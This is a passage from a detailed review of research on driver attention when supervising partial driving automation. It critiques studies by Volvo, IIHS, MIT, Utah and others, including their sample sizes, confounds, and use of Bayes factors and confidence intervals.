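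The paper makes the narrower claim that drivers in all three groups had higher odds of distraction or hands-free driving in the second fortnight. That fortnight may well be the better guide to long-term habits, but its evidence on distraction as a whole is thin. The odds ratios compare the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist on to the odds in manual driving, so 1 means no difference. In the second fortnight the ratio was 1.2 for group A, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.8, and 1.3 for group C, from 0.7 to 2.6. Only group B's ratio of 3.3 was clearly above 1, and it depends on the 36 minutes.

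The results for hands-free driving were also mixed. Group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the time they used Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, compared with 0.6% when driving manually. Group C's drivers also let go more often with the system on, but only for about 2% of the time, and group B's almost never did. The results are consistent with a real increase in distraction among people who use Level 2 heavily, but the trial can't show how large the increase is or whether it grows with experience.

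### Learning the Tesla's reminders

IIHS and the AgeLab also studied what happens when a car prompts its driver to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot checked for attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added tones, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

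The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Of these, 98% stopped at the first reminder. From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per mile rose by 26%, while warnings that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how to silence the reminder before it became annoying. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that drivers had learned from the system that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

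The 26% rise in reminders probably understates how much the drivers' behavior changed. In just over half of the initial reminders for which coders could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already touching the wheel, but not firmly enough for the sensor to detect. These partly false alarms fell from 80% of reminders in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Applying those shares to the weekly rates gives roughly 52 hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 189 in the fourth, more than three times as many. This estimate is rough because darkness or a poor view of the hands left gaps in the video data.

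Other behaviour around the reminders changed in the same way. By the fourth week, the share of time drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving had risen by 9 percentage points, as had the share they spent looking off the road. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner than in the first week. The reminders appeared on the central touchscreen, and while one was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, mostly because they were looking at the screen.

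Sixteen warnings ended in a lockout, and one driver caused twelve of them. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but much of that decline may come from this driver learning to respond sooner. A safeguard that most people never set off may still be useful because it stops the few who would otherwise ignore every warning. A sample of 14 is too small to estimate how common such drivers are. Coders also couldn't see where the driver was looking in 11 of the 16 lockouts.

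The study has a selection problem similar to the one in MIT's disengagement data, because Mueller and colleagues examined only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one. A driver who rests a heavy hand on the wheel and reads messages for ten minutes may trigger no warning, and so would never appear. The researchers also had no manual driving for comparison. The cars ran 12 different software versions during the study, so some of the week-to-week change could come from the cars. The direction of the main result is still believable, because drivers who are learning the timing of the warnings would be expected to get more hands-off reminders and fewer escalations.

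### Manual driving by choice and by instruction

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, addressed the question of what to compare automated driving with. They lent 30 commuters in and around Salt Lake City, Utah, one of five Level 2 cars (two Tesla models, a Volvo, a Nissan and a Cadillac) for six to eight weeks. None of the drivers had used Level 2 before. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on interstate highways whenever they felt comfortable, but required them to drive by hand on one randomly chosen day each week.

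For each of these control days, the researchers chose another day from the same week with similar weather. They could then study manual driving both when drivers chose it over available automation and when automation was unavailable. Coders taped over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on before labelling the drivers' behaviour. They removed the tape only afterwards, to record whether the automation was on, so their expectations about automation could not easily affect their judgements.

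| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with control days |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning, heavy eyelids and other signs of fatigue | More | No clear difference |
| Texting | More | No clear difference |
| All coded secondary tasks together | More | No clear difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

A conventional naturalistic study would have had only the data in the middle column and reported that automation makes people tired and distracted. Compared with the control days, only radio listening remained clearly higher, which Cooper and colleagues do not consider a significant safety concern.

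Drivers' choices about when to use automation probably explain most of the discrepancy. They used it less in bad weather, roadworks and slow traffic, where they would also be less inclined to text. In a hypothetical example, drivers text for 5% of the time on easy roads and 1% on difficult ones, whether or not the automation is on. If they used it on all the easy roads, and those made up 77% of their driving (roughly automation's share in the Utah recordings), they would text for 5% of the time with automation, 1% in manual driving by choice and about 4% on control days. Texting would be five times as common with automation as in manual driving by choice, even though automation had no effect on it. In the real data, the control days also usually fell between the other two conditions.

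The example also shows that the control-day comparison makes automation look slightly worse than it is, because it compares automated driving on mostly easy roads with manual driving on every kind of road. The randomisation would support a cleaner test that compares all driving on the free days, automated or not, with all driving on the control days. That would measure the effect of having the system available, which is close to what a regulator needs to know.

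The lack of a clear difference is weak evidence because, with only 30 drivers, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in texting. Habits could also have carried over between days. Drivers used their phones more as the weeks went by, on both control days and other days. The researchers suggest that people were getting comfortable in an unfamiliar car, and they note that texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because drivers were conscious of the cameras. But if supervising a car one day makes someone more relaxed about texting the next, comparing control days with other days would hide that effect. Ruling this out would require a separate group of drivers who never had automation.

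The cars also gave warnings more often as the weeks went on. Some drivers almost never got one, while others got nearly two a minute and treated them as a nuisance. The increase fits the Tesla trial and the idea that people learn how little the system will accept. However, drivers did not use the automation more as they gained experience, and had it on more than 70% of the time from early on.

Cooper and colleagues interpret their results as support for functional vigilance, the 2019 study's term for choosing well when to supervise and when to drive, and for noticing critical signals. They have good evidence about how drivers choose, but they did not test whether drivers notice critical signals, because they staged no hazards and did not count how many real ones drivers saw. Their finding weakens other studies that rely on periods when drivers chose to drive manually, including the Volvo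 trials, where group C's drivers may have used Pilot Assist mainly on the easiest stretches. The Mercedes study is less affected because it accounted for speed and bends, though not for traffic.

### Sixteen thousand takeovers

All the studies that lent people cars had 30 drivers or fewer. Wang and Zhou (2026) published a larger dataset, ADAS-TO, in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Most of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners add to their own cars. In about two-thirds of the clips the car's factory system was driving and the openpilot equipment only recorded. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after.

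ADAS-TO's larger number of drivers makes its results less dependent on a few people's habits. With the same assumed within-driver correlation of 0.05, and equal numbers of clips from each driver, ADAS-TO would provide as much information as about 5,100 independent events, compared with about 400 for the 2019 MIT data. The true number for ADAS-TO is lower because some volunteers contributed far more clips than others. Its range of cars also makes it less likely that one manufacturer's software update explains a result.

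The recordings give more detail about a takeover than a coder's verdict of "in time" or "late". Wang and Zhou used time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. They excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and red lights, leaving 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to the lane or following traffic. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of that group, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

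The drivers may still have responded promptly, since braking takes time to slow a car and the gap ahead can keep shrinking for a moment. But the result shows how much a verdict of "timely" depends on the threshold used. The researchers separately reviewed 749 takeovers with small margins, hard braking or other signs of danger. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on the one ahead, and in 40% of those the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. If MIT's coders had watched these clips, they might have found it harder to agree that every driver had responded in time.

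Some evidence also suggests that drivers intervene for good reasons. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted a human would allow. This supports the idea that they were watching the traffic and judging the system's performance, at least when they took over. The effect was modest, and accounting for this difference improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

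Having many recordings does not correct for the people and events they leave out. Drivers who install openpilot equipment are probably more interested in automation, and better informed about it, than ordinary owners. The labels are also imperfect. When the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals for 79.4% of clips. Adjusted for chance agreement, the score was 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

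More importantly, every released clip contains a takeover, so the dataset misses hazards that drivers failed to notice, as MIT's disengagement data did. Collecting more takeovers would not fix this. The public files include video of the road but not of the driver, so researchers can't use them to check whether the driver was watching the road before taking over.

Besides takeovers, Wang and Zhou analyzed 1,268 stretches of the same drives where the car closed on another vehicle and the automation stayed on. Some of those drivers may have been watching closely and decided that the automation was working well enough, while others may have been looking at a phone. Video of their faces would help to distinguish the two groups.

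## Simulator and test-track experiments

Researchers who place the hazards know how many each driver met, including those the driver never noticed. They can also randomly assign drivers to supervise or drive by hand, which makes it unlikely that a difference between the groups comes from the drivers' temperament or choice of road. These experiments avoid the selection problem in the studies of disengagements. In most of them, people who supervise miss more hazards as time passes, or respond to them later than people who steer. But the tasks are often very unlike an ordinary drive, so it is hard to say how large these effects would be on the road.

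### Forty minutes in the fog

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) put a small sample of 22 people in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. Their only job was to press a button when they saw a car stopped at a junction with its front end sticking out into the lane, a hazard the automation supposedly could not detect. By the end they detected about 30% fewer of these hazards, according to the press summary *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

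In 2019, Rice University announced a follow-up with 60 drivers, in which the same researchers varied the difficulty of the monitoring task. Participants travelled at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road and passed a stopped car every two or four seconds, depending on their group. Each car was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in nineteen intruded into the lane, by 38 centimetres, and participants had to identify these. In some groups the cars alternated between left and right, while in others the side was random.

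Accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes, and even the best group caught only about 88 percent of the hazards in the first ten minutes. Most of the drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods. Participants who had twice as many cars to inspect, or who could not predict which side a hazard would be on, missed more hazards throughout.

Greenlee and colleagues concluded that monitoring overloads people and wears out their attention, whereas McWilliams and Ward blame underload. The two explanations call for opposite remedies, since an underloaded driver needs more to do and an overloaded one needs a rest or an easier road. Overload is a convincing explanation for Greenlee's task, in which each participant in the faster groups judged 1,200 cars in 40 minutes. It is much less convincing for an empty motorway with nothing to inspect. In the other simulator studies that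 McWilliams and Ward reviewed, drivers often rated supervising as less work than driving by hand.

Participants in the 2019 experiment also pressed the button less often for cars that had stopped safely. In signal detection terms, their criterion became stricter, and this shift was more pronounced than their loss of sensitivity. The practice drive may have caused some of the shift. One car in ten was dangerous during practice, about twice the proportion in the main drive, so participants had good reason to press less as they learned that dangerous cars were rarer in the main drive. The practice drive does not explain the loss of sensitivity, however.

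### Manual drivers also tire

Neither of these experiments had a manual group, so neither could show that automation caused the decline. Anyone who peers into fog for 40 minutes will probably get worse at it, whether or not they are steering. What matters for a judgement about automation is the extra decline:

extra decline = (supervisors' early score − late score) − (manual drivers' early score − late score)

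Suppose the share of hazards detected falls from 90% to 65% among supervisors and from 85% to 70% among manual drivers. Automation accounts for only 10 points of the supervisors' 25-point fall, because the manual drivers also fell by 15 points. The supervisors finish just 5 points behind the manual drivers because they began 5 points ahead. Reporting only the 25-point fall would greatly overstate the harm from automation.

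Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) made this comparison in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, which appeared online in 2022. They gave manual drivers and supervisors of automated driving the same 40-minute task. Later papers describe the results differently. According to *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), detections fell in both groups, but only the supervisors became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and raised more false alarms. According to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), manual drivers' performance did not change. The title of the original paper fits the first account better, since "more severe" implies that manual drivers declined too. If they did, some of the fall in the 2018 experiment would have happened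 without automation.

Although the tasks were nearly identical, false alarms stayed level in the 2018 experiment, fell in the 2019 experiment, and rose among the supervisors in the manual comparison. The loss of detections looks repeatable, but the reason for it is unclear.

Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulator by hand for an hour and supervise it for another hour. Fatigue-related brain activity and the share of time participants' eyes were closed increased over the hour in each condition, and both were higher under automation. When driving by hand, participants also kept their lane less steadily as the hour went on. These are signs of tiredness rather than missed hazards, but they show why a manual-driving comparison is necessary.

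### Many hazards or one surprise

McWilliams and Ward tabulated 21 experiments from 20 articles, all but two of which used simulators. The figures below summarise their table.

| | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 33 | 10 to 184 |
| Longest drive, in minutes | 30 | 5 to 60 |
| Staged emergencies, in the 14 experiments that had any | 1 | 1 to 15 |

Ten of the 21 experiments had no manual driving for comparison. In nine, the longest drive was shorter than the half-hour that See gives as the minimum for a vigilance task. Two entries by overlapping teams may also describe the same experiment, because both list 168 people, drives of 10 and 30 minutes, and one emergency.

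Staging many hazards gives researchers plenty of data per person, but it changes the supervisor's task. In the faster groups of the 2019 experiment, a dangerous car appeared about every 0.6 miles, roughly twenty times as often as the drivers in the MIT study met a tricky situation on Autopilot. That rate might both exhaust people and keep them alert, and nobody can tell from the experiment alone which effect is larger.

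A single emergency is more realistic, because the driver has no reason to expect it. But a driver can be surprised this way only once, so each person yields one observation, and researchers have to compare different people after short and long drives. With one emergency per person, they would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in crashes from 20% to 40%. One experiment in the review had 30 people and two emergencies per drive, and found no significant difference between automated and manual driving. McWilliams and Ward cite it as an example of low statistical power, and its result should not be counted as evidence that the two are equally safe.

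### A rubbish bag on the test track

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees in a car on a Swedish test track. For half an hour the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. Then the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing either a car-shaped balloon or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds away.

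The first 30 drivers got brief instructions that told them to supervise but also said the car was designed to drive itself the whole way. The car braked for the obstacle. More than a third of these drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The car did not brake for the other 76 drivers. They got clearer instructions, and a display reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too long. Sixty of them also had half an hour of training, which explained that the system did not detect objects on the road. Ten to fifteen seconds before the obstacle, these 76 drivers were looking ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without reminders. Yet 21 of them (28%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 39%) hit the obstacle.

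Holding the wheel did not noticeably help either. Of the 60 trained drivers, 30 were in cars that reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of them crashed. Seven of the 30 who got no reminder also crashed. In interviews, drivers who crashed often said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. They rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for drivers who avoided the obstacle. But they gave these ratings afterwards, when trust was also a convenient explanation for having done nothing.

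Victor and colleagues concluded that many of the drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. Looking away also seems to have played a part, though. Among the trained drivers, about six of the 16 who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash.

No group drove by hand, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 28% would have crashed anyway with three seconds' warning. Volvo's employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do, although the researchers excluded those who worked on automation. Two of the first five drivers to hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene, and some participants assumed that nothing on a test track would be dangerous, so people who chose not to swerve around the bag might well swerve around a child.

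### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

A recent simulator experiment did include manual driving, and its results also suggest that the delay comes after the driver has seen the hazard. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people each completed four drives of about nine minutes on a simulated town road at 30 mph. They drove manually in two and supervised the automation with their hands off the wheel in the other two, with one drive of each kind in daylight and one after dark. The researchers told them that the automation would not respond to any hazard. Three of the six events in each drive needed action, and the other three only looked as if they might, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road and stopping at the edge.

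Eye-tracking showed no reliable difference in how soon people looked at the hazards. The supervisors seemed to look sooner in one of the six events, but Lee and colleagues suspect this was chance. The two conditions did differ in when people first braked or steered. The times below are averages, relative to the moment the hazard became real, for instance when the pedestrian stepped out.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising | Difference |
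|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 metres during these delays. Lee and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have expected the car to respond even though they had heard it would not, as on the Volvo track, or that they needed extra time to reach the controls.

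The rules of the experiment may account for part of the delay. Participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which discouraged them from taking over just because a pedestrian was walking towards the kerb. Supervisors were less likely to react to the pedestrians who stopped, when no reaction was needed. The threshold for a response may also matter, because any steering movement of more than two degrees counted, and people who steer by hand make small corrections anyway. Because the drives were short, with an event about once a minute, the experiment measured how supervisors respond in general rather than whether they get worse over time.

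An older experiment seems to contradict the concern about drivers looking away. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), participants sat in a stationary vehicle and did visual tasks of different lengths. When the task ended, a road scene appeared, and they pressed a button if it contained a hazard. Looking away for longer did not make them slower or less likely to detect an imminent hazard. Glaser and colleagues concluded that an imminent danger straight ahead captures attention by itself.

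That is good news for warnings that direct a driver's eyes to a hazard, which Glaser and colleagues set out to study. But timing began only once the participant was looking at the scene. On the road, a driver who is looking away when a hazard appears won't see it until they look back. Participants also only had to report the hazard, not judge whether the car would deal with it. Drivers could therefore detect a hazard as quickly as these participants did and still hit the rubbish bag.

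Other simulator results suggest that attention doesn't simply fade. Körber and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015), had 20 people supervise for about 42 minutes while responding to one of two kinds of signal. McWilliams and Ward report that response times in this sort of task did not consistently slow, although the participants blinked more and their minds wandered more. The signals may have kept people alert. Eddine and colleagues placed roadside billboards in two ten-minute drives, then gave their 27 participants an unannounced memory test. People looked at the billboards more, and recognised more of them, when the car was driving itself. They seem to have had spare attention, and gave some of it to things unrelated to supervising the car.

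### From the simulator to the road

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's Clock to the Open Road*, found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and the tasks used in published driving experiments. They also found that instructions and conditions differed greatly between simulators and real roads, so a result from one setting needs checking in the other.

The direction of the effect is the finding most likely to carry over to real roads. Supervisors did worse than manual drivers when researchers gave them a stream of parked cars to judge, a single emergency after a dull drive, or pedestrians in a town. These methods have different weaknesses, so one flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. An on-road study by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, offers some support.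 It used a detection task in four production cars, and according to Eddine and colleagues, performance declined more steeply under automation.

One weakness of most of these experiments is that participants had to use the automation, whereas an owner can switch it off when bored or uneasy. One study in McWilliams and Ward's table, with 184 people, gave some drivers the choice. Drivers still responded more slowly to an emergency with automation than in manual driving, which suggests that choice does not remove the problem. However, the people who chose to switch the system on may have been more tired than the others.

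The size of the effect is much less certain. Participants may try less hard in a simulator than on a motorway because a crash hurts nobody, which would exaggerate the problem. But they also know that researchers are watching, and Greenlee and colleagues took away their phones in the 2019 experiment, which would make the problem look smaller. The students in that experiment were 20 years old on average and had held a licence for about three and a half years, so their results may not hold for experienced drivers. Even with the same simulator and similar students, accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% depending on how many cars appeared and where. The 30% figure from the 2018 study therefore applies to that task and is not a sound basis for predicting how many hazards a Tesla owner will miss after 40 minutes.

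Nor would an accurate figure for missed hazards give the crash rate, which depends on the automation too:

crashes per mile = hazards per mile × share the automation mishandles × share of those the driver also mishandles

Experimenters set the first two quantities far above their normal values so that they can measure the third. If better software halved the second while less watchful drivers doubled the third, the crash rate would not change. The second and third probably move in opposite directions. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people supervised simulated cars whose emergency braking missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms. Drivers were more vigilant when the braking missed more hazards, and they coped better with a potentially fatal failure. An experiment with a car that fails every mile may therefore overestimate how well people would supervise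 one that fails once a year.

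## On-road experiments that found no difference

In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) at the University of Utah put 71 people in production cars on interstates, with sensors on the chest and scalp. They found little sign that people were less alert when supervising the automation than when driving manually, and called their results "extreme evidence" for no difference. The data make a large difference unlikely, but they are much weaker than "extreme" evidence that there is no difference at all.

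### Seventy-one beginners on two interstates

None of the 71 participants had used partial automation before; 39 were aged 21 to 42 and 32 were aged 43 to 64. They drove up to four cars, each on a different day: a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90. Each day, they made four drives of about 20 minutes, one by hand and one with automation on each of two interstates near Salt Lake City. I-15 is fairly straight and carries about 175,000 vehicles a day, while I-80 is more winding and carries about 19,000. The order of the drives varied between participants. They rested between drives, and a researcher sat in the passenger seat throughout.

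Because the researchers decided when the automation was on, drivers could not choose to use it only on easy stretches, as they could in most of the video studies. Each person also drove the same roads in both modes, so differences in temperament between drivers largely cancel out.

Lohani and colleagues compared three measures. The first was heart rate, which tends to rise with arousal. The second was heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which usually shrinks as mental demand rises. They calculated it as the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. If three successive gaps between heartbeats last 800, 830 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 30 and −20. The average of their squares is 650, so the RMSSD is the square root of 650, or about 25 milliseconds, which is close to these drivers' average.

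The third measure was the detection response task, a standard test of how much spare attention a driver has. A small motor taped to the driver's upper arm buzzed every three to five seconds, about 240 times per drive, and the driver pressed a finger switch against the steering wheel as quickly as possible. People respond more slowly and miss more buzzes when driving takes up more of their attention, but also when they are drowsy. The same group's technical report on these drives, *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that the task cannot tell the two states apart.

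None of the three measures differed significantly between supervising and driving by hand. The p-values were 0.82 for heart rate, 0.19 for RMSSD and 0.10 for reaction time. However, drivers responded more slowly with automation on in seven of the eight combinations of two age groups and four cars. The average difference across all eight was 14 milliseconds.

### How extreme is the evidence?

A p-value of 0.10 means that if automation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about one time in ten. This does not show that automation had no effect, because a study too small to detect a real effect could easily give the same result. Lohani and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which can provide evidence in favour of no effect.

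A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose a coin lands heads in 10 of 20 tosses. A fair coin does this 17.6% of the time. The rival hypothesis is that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. This gives each of the 21 possible results, from no heads to 20, a probability of 4.8%. The Bayes factor for a bias is 4.8/17.6, or 0.27, so the result favours a fair coin by 3.7 to 1. The rival hypothesis does worse because it spread more of its probability over results that did not happen.

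Lohani and colleagues report Bayes factors of 0.0002 for an effect of automation on heart rate and on reaction time, and 0.0004 for an effect on RMSSD. These correspond to odds of 5,000 to 1 and 2,500 to 1 in favour of no effect. The scale they use labels anything below 0.01 "extreme".

Their two models differ in more than the average effect of automation, which is a problem because the Bayes factor penalises the larger model for every extra term. The smaller model leaves automation out, and the larger one adds eight terms for it: one for the average effect, one for how the effect varies by age group, three for how it varies by car, and three for how it varies by combination of age group and car.

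A coin example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose someone tosses eight coins 20 times each. Seven land heads 10 times, and the eighth lands heads 15 times. Taken alone, the eighth coin gives a Bayes factor of 3.2 in favour of a bias, while each of the others gives 0.27. But comparing "all eight have unknown biases" with "all eight coins are fair" gives a Bayes factor of 0.27⁷ × 3.2, or about 0.0003. That is "extreme" evidence that all eight are fair, even though the eighth coin's results favour a bias. A regulator who wants to know the average effect of automation is like someone who cares only about the eighth coin.

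A common shortcut, based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), gives a rough Bayes factor for the average effect alone:

Bayes factor ≈ e^(F/2) / √n

Here F is the test statistic for automation, which measures how much adding automation to the model improves its fit, and n is the number of observations. A better fit raises the Bayes factor, while dividing by the square root of n penalizes the extra term. For reaction time, F was 2.76, and 192 visits with an average for each mode gave about 400 observations. The Bayes factor is therefore e^1.38 / 20, or about 0.2.

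| Measure | F | Reported Bayes factor (eight terms) | Average effect only, n = 400 | Average effect only, n = 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| RMSSD | 1.76 | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Reaction time | 2.76 | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

On reaction time, the data favour no effect by about 5 to 1, which is "moderate" on the same scale. The odds fall to about 2 to 1 in the last column, which uses the number of people instead of observations because repeated visits by one person are not independent. The shortcut is also biased towards no effect because it assumes that fairly large effects were plausible beforehand. The evidence on heart rate is stronger, but none of these figures is close to 5,000 to 1.

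A confidence interval is more useful here because it shows which effects the data rule out. The 95% interval for reaction time, calculated from the F statistic, runs from about 3 milliseconds faster with automation to 30 milliseconds slower. For heart rate, it is about a third of a beat per minute either way. A car at 110 km/h travels less than a metre in 30 milliseconds, so even a delay of that length would hardly matter if drivers braked as promptly as they answered the buzzer. That assumption is doubtful, since answering a buzzer requires no judgement about what the car will do.

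### A second analysis of the same drives

Strayer and colleagues had already analysed these drives for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, and found differences. They analysed the two interstates separately, whereas Lohani and colleagues averaged across them.

| Measure | By hand | With automation | p, Strayer and colleagues | p, Lohani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
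| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 73.6 | 73.5 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| RMSSD (milliseconds) | 27.0 | 27.1 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Reaction time (milliseconds) | 474 | 486 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Buzzes answered | 96% | 95% | below 0.001 | not tested |
| Parietal alpha (brain activity) | 2.35 | 2.24 | 0.049 | not covered |
| Nervousness (scale of 1 to 5) | 1.68 | 1.86 | below 0.001 | not covered |

Lohani and colleagues left the share of buzzes answered out of their analysis because scores were so close to 100% that they saw too little variation to study. Yet this measure shows a much clearer difference than reaction time does, with misses rising from about 4% to 5%. The p-value is probably too small, because the statistical model assumed that automation affects everyone equally and because such models work poorly with percentages near 100. Still, since Lohani and colleagues reported "no difference" in cognitive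 demands, they should have tested the measure most likely to contradict that finding.

Strayer and colleagues interpret the slower responses and extra misses as a good sign, because they think drivers gave more attention to the road and had less left for the buzzer. They cite parietal alpha, a brain rhythm that is strongest when the eyes are closed and weakens as people engage with what they see. It was slightly weaker with automation on, whereas drowsiness should have strengthened it. Drivers also said they felt more nervous, and one said that "you had to keep an eye on the vehicle".

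The brain evidence for this is limited. *This is your brain on autopilot* (McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in brain recordings from the same 71 people, either in parietal alpha or in frontal theta, a rhythm that tends to rise with mental effort. The null results from Lohani and McDonnell come from one experiment, so they should not count as two independent findings.

The heart measures may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest loss of alertness. Strayer and colleagues found that drivers responded to the buzzer more slowly on the winding I-80 than on I-15, and that their minds wandered less, but neither heart measure differed between the roads. Heart rate also did not rise with automation, although drivers reported more nervousness.

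The way Lohani and colleagues adjusted heart rates does not explain why they found no difference. They subtracted each driver's heart rate in the first two minutes of a drive from the average for the rest. The automation was apparently already on during those two minutes, so the subtraction would hide any effect that began immediately. But the heart rates in the table above are unadjusted, and they are just as close.

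### An earlier Tesla experiment, and the buzzer

Three years earlier, the Utah group had reported the opposite. In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) had 22 people drive a Tesla Model S along 63 miles of quiet interstate west of Salt Lake City, by hand in one direction and on Autopilot in the other. With Autopilot on, heart rate was 2.9 beats per minute lower, heart-rate variability was higher, and drivers took 1,068 milliseconds to respond to a buzz, compared with 879 by hand. Videos showed some of them yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open, but the drivers did not report more mind-wandering.

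The sample was small, and recording problems reduced it further, to 18 people for the reaction time analysis and 12 for heart rate. Even so, the 95% interval for the slowdown, about 40 to 340 milliseconds, lies entirely above the interval from the larger experiment. The two studies probably differed in some important way, unless the lost recordings distorted the smaller study's results.

One difference is how often the buzzer went off. In 2018 it buzzed once every five minutes, because the researchers did not want it to disturb natural changes in arousal. In the larger experiment it buzzed every few seconds, and having to answer 240 buzzes in 18 minutes may keep a driver alert. The task was the same in both modes, but it could help supervisors more, since they have less to do otherwise. That would shrink the difference the researchers were looking for.

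A pilot study in the appendix to Strayer and colleagues' report makes this suspicion more plausible. It used part of the same quiet interstate, and one of its three cars was again a Tesla Model S, but the buzzer went off every few seconds. The 24 people who drove the Tesla responded in 441 milliseconds with automation and 445 without, and their heart rates were almost identical too. So neither the road nor the make of car can explain the 2018 result by itself. The rare buzzer might, but so might the longer drive or chance. In 2018, drivers also had to report their state of mind at each buzz, which may have slowed their responses.

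The hint from the larger experiment is weaker. Compared with the first two minutes of each drive, before the buzzer started, heart rate rose by about half a beat per minute in both modes and RMSSD fell by about a millisecond. One might instead expect people to settle down on a quiet drive. But these changes are tiny, and two minutes is a short baseline.

Simulator research also suggests that an extra task can keep supervisors alert. In *Boring but demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) found that performance fell less over time when people supervising a simulated car occasionally did a task unrelated to driving. But a frequent signal does not always seem to prevent a decline, since Eddine and colleagues report a steeper one under automation from the 2023 experiment in four production cars. Lohani and colleagues found that time made no difference to their measures, so they left it out of their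 models. Researchers could test the buzzer's effect by randomly assigning some drivers to a buzz every few seconds and others to one every five minutes.

### Reduced attention after five minutes

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017), an earlier simulator experiment, found a change in brain activity but not in reaction times. Twenty people each completed six drives of about five minutes, three driving by hand and three supervising the automation. A tone sounded every second, and participants pressed a button when they heard a high-pitched one, which made up a fifth of the tones.

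The brain produces a voltage peak called the P3 about a third of a second after such a tone. Researchers commonly use the size of this peak to measure how much attention a person gives to the tone. The P3 was smaller when the car drove itself, and participants also rated those drives as less mentally demanding. Yet they responded equally quickly in both modes and got more than 98% of the tones right. If attention can fall without affecting performance on an easy task, a similar drop in attention might not have shown up in the Utah group's reaction times.

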